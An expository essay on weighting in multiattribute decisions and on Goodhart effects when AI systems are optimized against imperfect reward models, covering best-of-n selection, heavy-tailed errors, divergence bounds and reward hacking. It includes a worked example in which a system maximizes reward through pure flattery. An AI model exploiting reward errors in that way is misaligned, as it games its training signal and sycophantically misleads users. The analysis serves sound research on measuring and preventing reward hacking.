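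$$\frac{w^{\mathsf T}Rv}{\sqrt{\,w^{\mathsf T}Rw\;\cdot\;v^{\mathsf T}Rv\,}}$$

The numerator measures how much the two scores vary together, and the denominator adjusts for how much each varies by itself. Dawes gives the example of $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$. The first score gives $Y$ twice the weight of $X$ and the second gives it half, yet their correlation is 0.80 if $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated.

How closely a score with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two attributes matches an equally weighted score depends on the correlation between the attributes. If the attributes have a correlation of +0.5, the two scores have a correlation of 0.945 and will order most options the same way. The correlation between the scores drops to 0.69 if the attributes' correlation is −0.5, and to 0.36 if it is −0.9.

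The reason is easy to see after splitting the first score into two parts:

$$0.8x+0.2y=0.5\,(x+y)+0.3\,(x-y)$$

Equal weights capture only the first part, the sum of the attributes. When the attributes tend to rise and fall together, the options vary much more in their sums than in their differences. At a correlation of +0.5, the sum has a variance of 3 and the difference has a variance of 1. Once these are multiplied by the squares of 0.5 and 0.3, the first part accounts for 89 percent of the score's variance. At −0.9, the variances are 0.2 and 3.8, and the first part accounts for only 13 percent, so equal weights ignore most of what distinguishes the options.

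The formula also shows how badly equal weights can do. With $k$ attributes that all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, the worst case puts all the true weight on one attribute. The squared correlation between the scores is then

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

If two standardized attributes have a correlation of 0.5, scores using equal weights have a correlation of at least 0.87 with scores using the true weights, as long as no true weight is negative. Einhorn and Hogarth worked out this kind of minimum in 1975. *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) quotes their conclusion that the minimum "is high for most applied situations". Einhorn and Hogarth added that equal weights use up no data, contain no estimation error and can't put two attributes in the wrong order of importance.

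In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) argued that equal weights lose little even when the true weights are known. He took $k$ uncorrelated attributes with true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaced every weight with 0.5. Wainer calculated that this loses less than $k/96$ of the outcome's variance on average. Laughlin published a correction in 1978. The average squared distance between a true weight and 0.5 is 1/48, so the expected loss is $k/48$, double Wainer's figure.

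Rozeboom (1979) pointed out a second problem in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*. When attributes are uncorrelated, the squares of their weights add up to the share of the outcome's variance that they explain. Weights that average 0.5 have squares that average more than 0.25, so four of them would explain more than 100 percent. Wainer's assumptions can therefore hold for three attributes at most. With three, the true weights would explain about 81 percent of the variance on average, and equal weights would lose about 6 percentage points of that. The loss is small, but Wainer's subtitle, "It Don't Make No Nevermind", overstates how little the weights matter.

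Rozeboom's replacement covers any number of attributes. Let $V$ be the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average, and let $\alpha$ be a standard measure of consistency that approaches 1 as the attributes become more numerous and more closely related. The squared correlation between the weighted and equal-weighted scores is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+V^2(1-\alpha)}$$

With 20 attributes, an average correlation of 0.2 between them and a $V^2$ of 0.5, this comes to 0.92. But the approximation describes typical weights, and some weights give a much lower value. For example, the items on an aptitude test might mostly reflect general ability and, half as strongly, the difference between verbal and mathematical skill. If the true weights follow that second pattern, the squared correlation can drop to about 0.8. Rozeboom thought there was little reason to prefer equal weights in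 general, but he accepted that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort".

This insensitivity makes it hard to learn the right weights from data. Waller shows in *Fungible weights in multiple regression* that with three or more attributes, for any set of weights other than the best one, infinitely many others fit the data exactly as well. Different weights are hardest to tell apart when they produce similar scores, as they do when the attributes rise and fall together. If accuracy and clarity go together in most of the answers people compare, people's choices will reveal little about how much of one they would give up for the other. A reward model fitted to those choices may predict similar ones very well and still have the wrong weights when a system has to trade accuracy against clarity.

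### What changes when someone has to choose

Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, agreed that weights hardly matter when no attributes are negatively correlated, then examined a case where some were. The Automobile Club of Southern California had scored 24 cars on 11 attributes, with up to 20 points for fuel economy and up to 3 for a small turning circle. Cars that did well on fuel economy tended to do badly on acceleration. Newman tried three sets of weights, and they did not all rank the same car first.

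In *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978), equal weights led to choosing a car worth 59 points by the club's own weights, 13 percent less than the best car, which was worth 68. Weights based only on the order of importance (11 for the most important attribute, 10 for the next and so on) led to choosing the best car.

McClelland argued that negative correlations between attributes are normal whenever people have a real decision to make. Getting more of one good thing often means giving up some of another, as when a faster way to work is also more expensive. Even if the attributes are positively correlated across all the options, they usually stop being so once the chooser has discarded the dominated ones. With two attributes, any remaining option that is better than another on one attribute must be worse on the other. An admissions committee needs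 no weights to prefer an applicant with a test score of 700 and a grade average of 3.8 to one with 400 and 2.5, but it does need them to choose between an applicant with high scores and low grades and one with low scores and high grades.

Stillwell and Edwards show this with eight imaginary cars, each with random scores on four attributes. The second and third attributes have a correlation of 0.06 across all eight cars, but −0.89 across the four that are not dominated.

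They also report an unpublished 1973 simulation by David Seaver, who seems to have been the first in their laboratory to see the point. Seaver took 1,000 options with five attributes and very unequal true weights, from 81 for the most important attribute down to 1 for the least. Over all the options, the correlation between the true score and an equal-weighted score was 0.75, which is what the formula gives for uncorrelated attributes. Over the 100 options that were not dominated, it was 0.51. Weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which have the right order but are far too even, still gave a correlation of 0.96 over the undominated options. Reversing the true weights gave a correlation of 0.16 over all the options and −0.27 over the undominated ones.

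Negative correlations between attributes can still make equal weights perform badly when there are many attributes, even though the correlations must then be weaker. If $k$ attributes all have the same correlation with each other, it can't be lower than $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.14 for eight attributes. In McClelland's simulations, the average correlation on a frontier was usually close to this limit. When a Massachusetts school board had to choose how to divide a fixed budget among four subjects, the average correlation was −0.33, which is the limit for four attributes. With eight attributes and an average correlation of only −0.11, the squared correlation between equal-weighted and true scores can be as low as 0.03.

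The strength of this objection depends on how many options someone is going to pick. Dawes defended using correlations because most social choices involve ranking, such as finding the best applicants for a limited number of places. A university that admits 20 students can't start by discarding every dominated applicant, because someone who is worse than the best applicant on everything may still deserve the second place. The positive correlations in the full list therefore still help, but they stop helping when there is only one place or when a system searches for the single output with the highest score.

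### What a wrong choice costs

Two scores can have a low correlation even when choosing by the wrong one loses little value, because the options on the efficient frontier may all be almost equally good. For this reason, McClelland moved from measuring correlations to measuring the share of the best attainable value that a chooser gets.

Scores from equal weights can correlate highly with the true scores and still lead to a much worse choice. In Stillwell and Edwards's example, suppose the buyer's true weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Across the four remaining cars, the equal-weight scores have a correlation of 0.90 with the true scores, mainly because both put the same two poor cars far behind. But they rank the top two cars in opposite order, so the buyer ends up with a car whose true score is 65.1 instead of one whose true score is 78.7, a loss of 17 percent.

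The opposite happens when the frontier is a quarter circle, $x^2+y^2=1$. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 on $x$ and 0.4 on $y$, and the proxy swaps them. On a circle, the best point lies in the same direction as the weights, so the true optimum is about (0.83, 0.55), with a true value of 0.721. The proxy's optimum is about (0.55, 0.83), with a true value of 0.666. The loss is 7.7 percent, even though the true and proxy scores have almost no correlation over the frontier.

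On the straight line $x+y=1$, the same error causes a much larger loss. The true optimum is (1, 0), worth 0.6, but the proxy's optimum is (0, 1), worth 0.4, which is a third less. McClelland uses the family of curves $x^a+y^a=1$ to cover the cases in between. A large $a$ makes the frontier nearly square, so some option is close to the maximum on both attributes. The table shows the result of applying the reversed weights to four of these curves.

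| Frontier | Correlation between the attributes | Correlation between true and proxy scores | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^8+y^8=1$ | −0.73 | 0.6 | 1% |
| $x^3+y^3=1$ | −0.86 | 0.3 | 4% |
| $x^2+y^2=1$ (quarter circle) | −0.93 | about 0 | 7.7% |
| $x+y=1$ (line) | −1 | −1 | 33% |

McClelland thought that most practical problems fall between the first row and the last. Beyond the first row, one option scores at least 0.92 on both attributes, so there is hardly a decision to make. If the frontier bends inwards instead, a weighted sum is always highest at one of the two ends.

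The curve limits how far the choice moves. On the circle, a small change in the weights moves the best point slightly along the edge, and the loss grows with the square of the error, as the second-order formula predicts. On the line, a change in the weights has no effect until they cross one half, when the choice jumps from one end to the other. If the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, using 0.9 and 0.1 on the line loses nothing, while using 0.49 and 0.51, a closer estimate, loses a third of the value.

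The percentages still depend on the zero point. The worst option on either frontier is (0, 1), which is worth 0.4. If we set the zero point there, the reversed weights lose 17 percent of the difference between the best and worst options on the circle and 100 percent on the line, because on the line they select the worst option.

The guarantee for proxies that are nearly right everywhere also limits the loss from wrong weights. Suppose two attributes each run from 0 to 1, the weights add up to one, and each weight is wrong by $\delta$. The proxy then differs from the true value by at most $\delta$ for any option, so the loss is at most $2\delta$. With an error of 0.2, the loss can't exceed 0.4, and on the line it was 0.2. Modest errors in the weights can therefore cause only modest losses on any frontier, as long as the attributes stay within fixed limits. If an attribute can grow without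 limit, an error of 0.01 in its weight can change the score by any amount.

Getting the order of importance right removes much of the remaining risk, and on the line it removes all of it. On the quarter circle, weights of two-thirds and one-third lose at most 11 percent when they favour the right attribute. McClelland's conclusion that errors make very little difference if the order is correct is a bit too strong, because putting all the weight on one of two equally important attributes loses 29 percent on the quarter circle. But a rough ranking, turned into weights that aren't too extreme, does well in all of his examples and is far easier to get from people than exact numbers.

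Both sides of the dispute used the same real case. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an armed person from firing back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, but opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which criteria mattered to them and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on those criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the criteria, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. This led to a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them seriously, and the city adopted it.

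Dawes presents this as a success for simple addition. The new bullet was an improvement under any weights, because it beat the old one on every attribute, but it was not necessarily the best choice. McClelland found that only three of the 80 bullets in the study could rank first, whatever the weights. On scales from 0 to 1 for stopping power and for avoiding injury, they scored (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0). With equal weights, the second ranks first. Choosing it gave the city at least 85 percent of the attainable value if the true weight on stopping power was between 0 and 0.6, but 65 percent if it was 0.7. With so few options, the frontier has sharp corners, so a fairly small disagreement about weights can change the best choice from one extreme to a quite different bullet.

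### When one attribute multiplies another

All these calculations assume that value is a sum, so that plenty of one attribute can make up for a lack of another. Sometimes it can't. For example, a medicine that works perfectly is useless if no patient can swallow it.

Let the true value be the product $xy$, with the options on the same quarter circle. The best option is balanced, at about (0.71, 0.71), and has a value of 0.5. Optimizing a proxy that includes only $x$ leads to (1, 0), where the true value is zero. If the true value were the equally weighted sum of $x$ and $y$, the same omission would lose 29 percent of the best achievable value.

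The omission does more damage here than the additive form of the proxy. A weighted sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 is the wrong formula for a product, yet it leads to a point worth 92 percent of the maximum. Equal weights find the maximum exactly. As the weight on $y$ shrinks, the losses mount quickly:

| Proxy's weights on $x$ and $y$ | Share of the product's best value lost |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0% |
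| 0.6, 0.4 | 7.7% |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 78% |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 98% |
| 1, 0 | 100% |

So including an attribute isn't enough if its weight is close to zero. The ellipse experimenters also used products, multiplying the features in pairs and adding the results. Equal weights still reached a correlation of 0.97, but they included all three features, and the subjects were estimating the values of given ellipses rather than searching for one that scored well on one feature by giving up the others. Theorists have since proved much more general results about what happens when an optimizer ignores an attribute that people value.

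### Options that are worse in every respect

Winterfeldt and Edwards later warned that large losses become possible when a decision-maker can choose dominated options, which their earlier flat-maximum argument about decisions with two possible states of the world had left out. A dominated option may be far below the best attainable value at every probability, so no nearby belief would make it a good choice.

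A weighted sum never ranks a dominated option first if all the weights are positive. Suppose option A matches option B on every attribute and beats it on at least one. Subtracting B's score from A's gives a sum of weights times differences, in which no term is negative and at least one is positive, so A scores higher and B can't come first. The same argument works for any score that always rises when one attribute improves and the others stay the same. This is why Dawes could remark that any weighting rule would have picked one of the eight Denver bullets that were not dominated. But if the renter's spreadsheet gives quiet zero weight, two flats with the same rent and commute will tie, and she may take the noisier one.

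A feature with no value of its own removes the protection entirely. Imagine a system that has to divide its effort between the substance of an answer and flattery. If it puts a share $r$ into substance, it can reach any combination of accuracy $x$ and completeness $y$ with $x^2+y^2=r^2$, and the rest, $1-r$, goes into flattery. People value accuracy at 0.6, completeness at 0.4 and flattery at nothing. The reward has exactly the right weights on accuracy and completeness, but it also pays $c$ for each unit of flattery. The most it can pay is

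$$0.721\,r+c\,(1-r)$$

If $c$ is 0.70, the highest-scoring answer contains no flattery, and the error causes no loss. Raising $c$ to 0.75 makes the highest-scoring answer pure flattery, with no accuracy or completeness, so the loss is total. Every answer that is partly accurate and partly complete is better than this one on the attributes people care about.

A reward model fitted in the usual way can prefer the worse of two outputs even when one dominates the other, because it works from the text of an output and not from a list of attribute scores. Comparisons in which one answer is better in every respect will usually push the ratings the right way for similar answers, but they don't force the ratings to rise with accuracy or completeness everywhere else. The 1970s results on weights therefore carry over most directly to rewards built as an explicit sum of attributes. To apply them to a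 learned reward, one would first have to check that it never prefers an output that is dominated by the alternative.

A designer can ensure that a score rises with each attribute only if someone has listed the attribute and can measure it. Even then, bad measurements can lead to a dominated choice. A renter may give a flat on a main road a high score for quiet because the advertisement calls it peaceful, and sign the lease although another flat on her list is cheaper, closer to work and actually quieter.

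## What happens as optimization gets stronger?

Most of the research on weights covers a single choice from a fixed list, but developers can also search much harder than that. A proxy that works in a mild search may fail in a harder one, depending mostly on how often it makes very large errors.

### Picking the best of n

In the simplest model, the options' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each option's proxy score is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error, and the scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with the true values. Someone draws $n$ options and picks the one with the highest score.

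With a perfect proxy, she would get on average the expected maximum of $n$ draws from the normal curve, written $M_n$. This grows slowly, because a normal curve has so few extreme values. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the classical result that it never exceeds $\sqrt{2\log n}$. With an imperfect proxy, an option whose score is $s$ standard deviations above average has an expected true value of $\rho s$. The winning score is $M_n$ standard deviations above average, so the winner's expected true value is

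$$\rho\,M_n$$

The table shows the results for a correlation of 0.9.

| Options | Perfect proxy | Proxy with $\rho=0.9$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 0.39 |

The relative loss, measured from what she would get by picking at random, is 10 percent in every row, but the absolute loss grows with $M_n$. The amount of wasted search grows faster still. With a perfect proxy, she would need only about 51 options to do as well as she does with 100 using this one, and about 2,250 to do as well as she does with 10,000. In this model, though, extra options always help, even when the proxy is moderately wrong.

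### The winner's score is too high

The proxy's score for the winning option is a poor guide to that option's true value. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive.

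Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then exceeds its option's true value by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, this disappointment is about 2, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes. It is smaller when the options' true values differ. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, correcting a published figure of 0.22 that came from a simulation error.

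Disappointment differs from loss. Someone who picks among three equally good options loses nothing, however inflated the winning estimate is. In the best-of-100 example, the winner's score averages 2.79 and its true value averages 2.26, so the disappointment is 0.53, about twice the loss.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which pull each one towards what was plausible beforehand. In the model with $\rho=0.9$, this multiplies every score by $\rho^2$, or 0.81. The adjustment removes the disappointment, but the loss remains because shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change the ranking.

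Adjusting scores for their expected error can change the ranking if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose option A has an estimate of 3 with a typical error of 2, and option B has an estimate of 2 with a typical error of 0.5. If true values follow a standard normal distribution, the adjusted estimates are 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so B is the better choice. A reward model is usually least reliable on unfamiliar outputs, so a similar adjustment would lower their scores the most.

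### When a few errors are enormous

An option can get a very high score because it is very good or because the proxy badly overrates it. If true value and error are both normally distributed, the most likely explanation is a mixture of both. Large errors become rare so quickly that an error big enough to produce the whole score is far less likely than a good option with a moderate error. With $\rho=0.9$, an option that scores 5 has an expected true value of about 4.

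A *heavy-tailed* error behaves differently because its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so very large errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose that the chance of an error above $x$ is proportional to $1/x^3$, while true values still follow a normal curve, and that an option needs a total of 20 to make the shortlist. An option with a true value of 0 then needs an error of at least 20, while one with a true value of 2 needs at least 18. Errors above 18 are only 1.4 times as common as errors above 20, but options worth about 2 are seven times rarer than options worth about 0, so most of the shortlist consists of ordinary options with huge errors.

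At a cutoff of 200, a true value of 2 improves an option's chance of reaching the shortlist by only 3 percent. The shortlist then looks almost like a random sample of all the options, so its average true value falls back towards zero.

A proxy like this can look excellent before optimization. Suppose a proxy is exactly right on 999 outputs in 1,000 and overrates the other by at least a point, and the chance of an error larger than $x$ points falls as $1/x^3$. Its correlation with the true value is 0.9985. The table shows what happens as the cutoff rises.

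| Proxy score above | Share of outputs | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 43 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 1 in 690 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 1 in 17,000 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 1 in 89,000 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1 in 940,000 | 0.31 |

Selection works very well until it keeps only about one output in a thousand, but beyond that most of the gain disappears. By contrast, a proxy with normal errors and a correlation of only 0.9 would still give an average true value of about 4.0 when selecting one output in 89,000. When selection is this strong, the size of the worst errors matters more than the overall correlation.

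Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results, assuming the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of the selected options returns to the average over all options as the cutoff rises. (The theorem requires a condition slightly stronger than a heavy tail.) If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit.

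The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the result, which is only that optimization ends up achieving nothing.

### Why a KL penalty does not prevent this

Kwa and colleagues proved that the KL penalty can fail completely to contain a proxy's errors if the proxy's scores have a heavy tail. In that case, some systems have an arbitrarily high average proxy score while their KL divergence from the base distribution is arbitrarily close to zero.

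To build one, choose a very high score $t$ and raise the probability of outputs scoring above $t$ to $c/t$. These outputs add at least about $c$ to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\text{score}>t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed score, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as $t$ rises.

With the proxy from the last table, let $c$ be 10 and $t$ be 10,000. The system gives a wildly overrated output once in every 1,000 outputs and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy score rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.03. If $t$ is a million, the divergence is about 0.0004. Average true value hardly changes in either case, because nearly all outputs are the same as before.

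This trick doesn't work if the scores have light tails. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that if the scores' tails are no heavier than those of a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{gain in average score}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

With a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 50.

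Kwa and colleagues prove that such systems exist, but not that training will find them. They think the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the score and the divergence will more likely grow together, which could still produce real improvement. They also note that a bounded reward rules out the problem. But capping a reward can create a new error. For example, if a trading system's reward ignores very large gains and losses, it gives the system no incentive to pursue those gains or avoid those losses.

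### Harmless, useless or harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens for several combinations of tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sorted the outcomes into four types by what happens to true value as selection becomes extreme.

| Type | True value of the selected options | Example |
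|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed true values, light-tailed errors |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, but the proxy stops distinguishing among the best | Normal true values and errors |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | True values from 0 to 1, exponential errors |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed errors that tend to be larger for worse options |

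The weak type covers very different results. If true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the errors are exponential with an average of 0.1, the selected options' true value levels off at about 0.9, and further selection neither helps nor harms. If the errors follow a power law like the one above, true value rises and then falls back to the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the second case strong because the proxy becomes negatively correlated with true value among the top-scoring options.

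When both the true values and the errors follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. If the true values do, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to true value among the highest-scoring options. If the errors do, the harm may not appear until selection is very strong. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, it begins only when someone selects about one option in four million.

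One rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be depends on the correlation between the proxy and the true value. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest safe selection is roughly the top half of the options, and with 0.99 it is the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule assumes bounded true values with power-law errors, and it is far too strict elsewhere. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.9, choosing the option with the highest proxy score out of 10,000 still captures 90 percent of the possible gain.

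These results mostly assume that errors are unrelated to true value. If the two are jointly normal, a relationship between them matters little. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula then implies that a proxy that is positively correlated with true value at the start keeps improving it, however extreme the selection. With heavy tails, a relationship can make outcomes much worse. In their example, true value starts at an average of 1 and large errors are more likely for bad options. At a proxy score of 100, true value averages about 0.0001. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where true value falls without limit because the errors have heavier tails where outcomes are worse, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value.

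A relationship between a proxy's error and true value can also do damage when the error has light tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad options, but makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on options worth between −1 and 1. Its errors average zero at every level of true value. If the cutoff on the proxy score is high enough, though, nearly all the selected options are mediocre ones that the proxy overrates. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value of the selected options tends to 0 as the cutoff rises. It actually tends to 1, since the best of the mediocre options need the smallest errors to pass the cutoff, but their main point stands because true value stops rising.

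El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how far users' tastes drift towards whatever they have just seen. Across 100,000 possible settings, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting actually scored 56,539, but the setting with the highest predicted score actually scored 986, less than 2 percent as much. The simulation has a very sharp maximum, since satisfaction halves when a recommendation misses the user's taste by about 0.003 on a scale where that taste is 0.2. It shows how badly a well-correlated proxy can fail without a flat maximum, but gives little evidence about how often real systems are like this.

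### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The small model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's on the chat model's text. The distribution of Starling's scores on random text was ambiguous.

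An automated search for text that Starling would score very highly reached a score of 2.24 at most, against an average of 0.33. A system that gave this output 1 percent of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, but its KL divergence from the chat model would be more than 13, because the chat model would almost never write such text. Heavy tails would instead allow a large increase in average score with little KL divergence.

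The evidence is reassuring about moderate selection but weak about extreme selection. The proxy in the invented example, which overrates one output in 1,000, would easily pass the same test. A sample of 16,000 would contain about 16 overrated outputs, and the largest error would typically be around 3 points, which is hard to notice when good outputs score 3 or 4. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts. They also measured scores rather than errors, although they argue that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors.

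The finding by Kwa and colleagues doesn't explain why other researchers have measured overoptimization in reward models, since light-tailed errors that are independent of true value shouldn't cause it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, and that optimizing for them produces features people dislike.

### A bound that needs no assumption about tails

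A general bound comes from comparing what the proxy promises with what the system delivers. Let $p$ be the base distribution and $q$ the distribution after optimization. Write $e$ for the proxy's score minus the true value, and $w=q/p$ for how many times more probable optimization has made each output. The average error over the new outputs equals the average of $w$ times $e$ over the old ones. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, so

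$$\mathbb{E}_q[e]=\mathbb{E}_p[w\,e]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[e^2]}=\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\times\;\text{root-mean-square error}$$

Here $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) is the average of $(w-1)^2$ over the base distribution. It counts large increases in probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the same step.

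For best-of-n, the multiplier is easy to work out. Rank the base outputs by proxy score, and let $u$ be the share that an output beats. The output wins only if it beats all $n-1$ others, so best-of-n makes it $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as probable as before. Averaging the square of this over all ranks gives

$$1+\chi^2=\frac{n^2}{2n-1}$$

which agrees with the value in Mroueh's table of divergences. The multiplier is the square root of this, about 7 for $n=100$ and 71 for $n=10{,}000$. If a proxy on a scale from 0 to 1 has a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the gap between promised and delivered value is at most 0.07 in the first case and 0.71 in the second.

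KL divergence, which for best-of-n is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, rises only from 3.6 to 8.2 while the multiplier grows tenfold. Both formulas are exact if no two outputs tie, and are upper bounds otherwise. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the example of asking for the capital of France. A language model gives nearly the same answer every time, so drawing more answers barely changes what the user gets.

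### Why the worst case is so much gloomier

In the normal model with $\rho=0.9$, the error has a standard deviation of 0.48, and the general bound on the gap is far above the actual gap. Applying Mroueh's inequality to the errors instead of the scores gives a bound between the two. This bound holds for any errors with tails no heavier than a normal curve's, even if the errors are related to true value.

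| Outputs drawn | Gap in the normal model | Limit if errors have normal-type tails | Limit from root-mean-square error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 2.0 | 34 |

The general bound is so high because it allows for errors in the worst possible place. To reach it, the error on each output would have to be proportional to how much more probable optimization makes that output. For best-of-100, the proxy would have to be almost perfect except on roughly the top-scoring 1 percent of outputs, which it would badly overrate. Normal errors are spread over both good and bad outputs, and most of them never affect which output is selected.

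Which errors are worst also depends on $n$. Suppose a proxy is perfect except that it overrates one output in 10,000 by a point, and these outputs outscore all the others. Its root-mean-square error is 0.01. Best-of-100 selects such an output only 1 percent of the time, so the average gap is 0.01, well below the limit of 0.07. Best-of-10,000 selects one 63 percent of the time, so the average gap is 0.63, close to the limit of 0.71.

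*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses correlation to measure a proxy's quality. If both the proxy and the true value have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the base distribution, the same reasoning gives

$$\text{true value}\;\ge\;\rho\times\text{proxy score}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$$

With $\rho=0.9$ and normally distributed scores, this guarantees that selecting from up to about 40 outputs improves on the base distribution, with the largest guaranteed gain at about eight. Beyond 40, the correlation alone doesn't rule out that selection makes the results worse.

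None of this applies to a proxy that is accurate on every output, because the guarantee for such proxies holds for any $n$. A participant in the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* concludes that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalization rather than approximation. The other participant objects that when they tried, at age 20, to read as many pages a day as possible, they drifted towards lighter books. Light books are familiar, but a page count badly overrates them, so a proxy can have large errors even on familiar options.

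### Choosing how hard to search

The gap between promise and delivery isn't yet the loss, since a developer who draws too few outputs may miss the good ones. Huang and colleagues analysed both problems together. They measure *coverage* by $C$, which is $1+\chi^2$ for the best policy relative to the base distribution. If a model answers a question correctly one time in ten, and the best policy gives only those correct answers, $C$ is 10. For true values between 0 and 1 and a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$, the loss from best-of-n is at most roughly

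$$\frac{C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term falls as the search finds better outputs, and the second rises as it finds more of the proxy's mistakes. With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the sum is 0.20 at $n=100$, reaches its lowest value of 0.19 at about 160, and climbs back to 1.0 at 10,000.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows this way, so the second term isn't just a weakness of the proof. Even with the best choice of $n$, the worst-case loss shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, so cutting the error to an eighth cuts that loss to a quarter.

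*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the *hacking threshold* as the point beyond which more selection no longer increases true reward. The threshold is hard to find because the best $n$ depends on the coverage and the proxy's error, and both can vary between prompts.

Huang and colleagues propose choosing outputs at random instead of always taking the top one, with each output's probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. This amounts to penalizing $\chi^2$ divergence instead of KL divergence. Probabilities then rise linearly with scores instead of exponentially, which limits how common any one overrated output can become. With the right setting, the worst-case loss is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, or 0.03 in the example, and drawing more outputs doesn't raise it. They also proved that no method can do much better in every case, because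 the proxy doesn't contain enough information.

Later work extends this idea of deliberate caution. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that, in a model with normally distributed outputs, cautious selection beats best-of-n when the level of caution is set correctly. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares caution with trusting the fitted reward. The guarantee for caution depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, while the guarantee for trusting the reward depends on coverage of every policy the learner might choose. But the cautious method requires the size of the reward model's error and the coverage of each candidate policy, and developers rarely know these.

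Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to set the degree of caution for each prompt from the scores of the sampled outputs. They recommend bold selection for light tails and caution for heavy ones, and report better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But their scores run from 0 to 1, so a "heavy tail" here means that many outputs score near the top, not that a few have enormous errors. The scores alone can't show which of the top ones are wrong.

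Adding a safety filter introduces another source of error. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that select the best-scoring output among those a learned model judges safe. Its bound on the loss has a separate term for the safety model's error, and that term also grows with the square root of a coverage measure.

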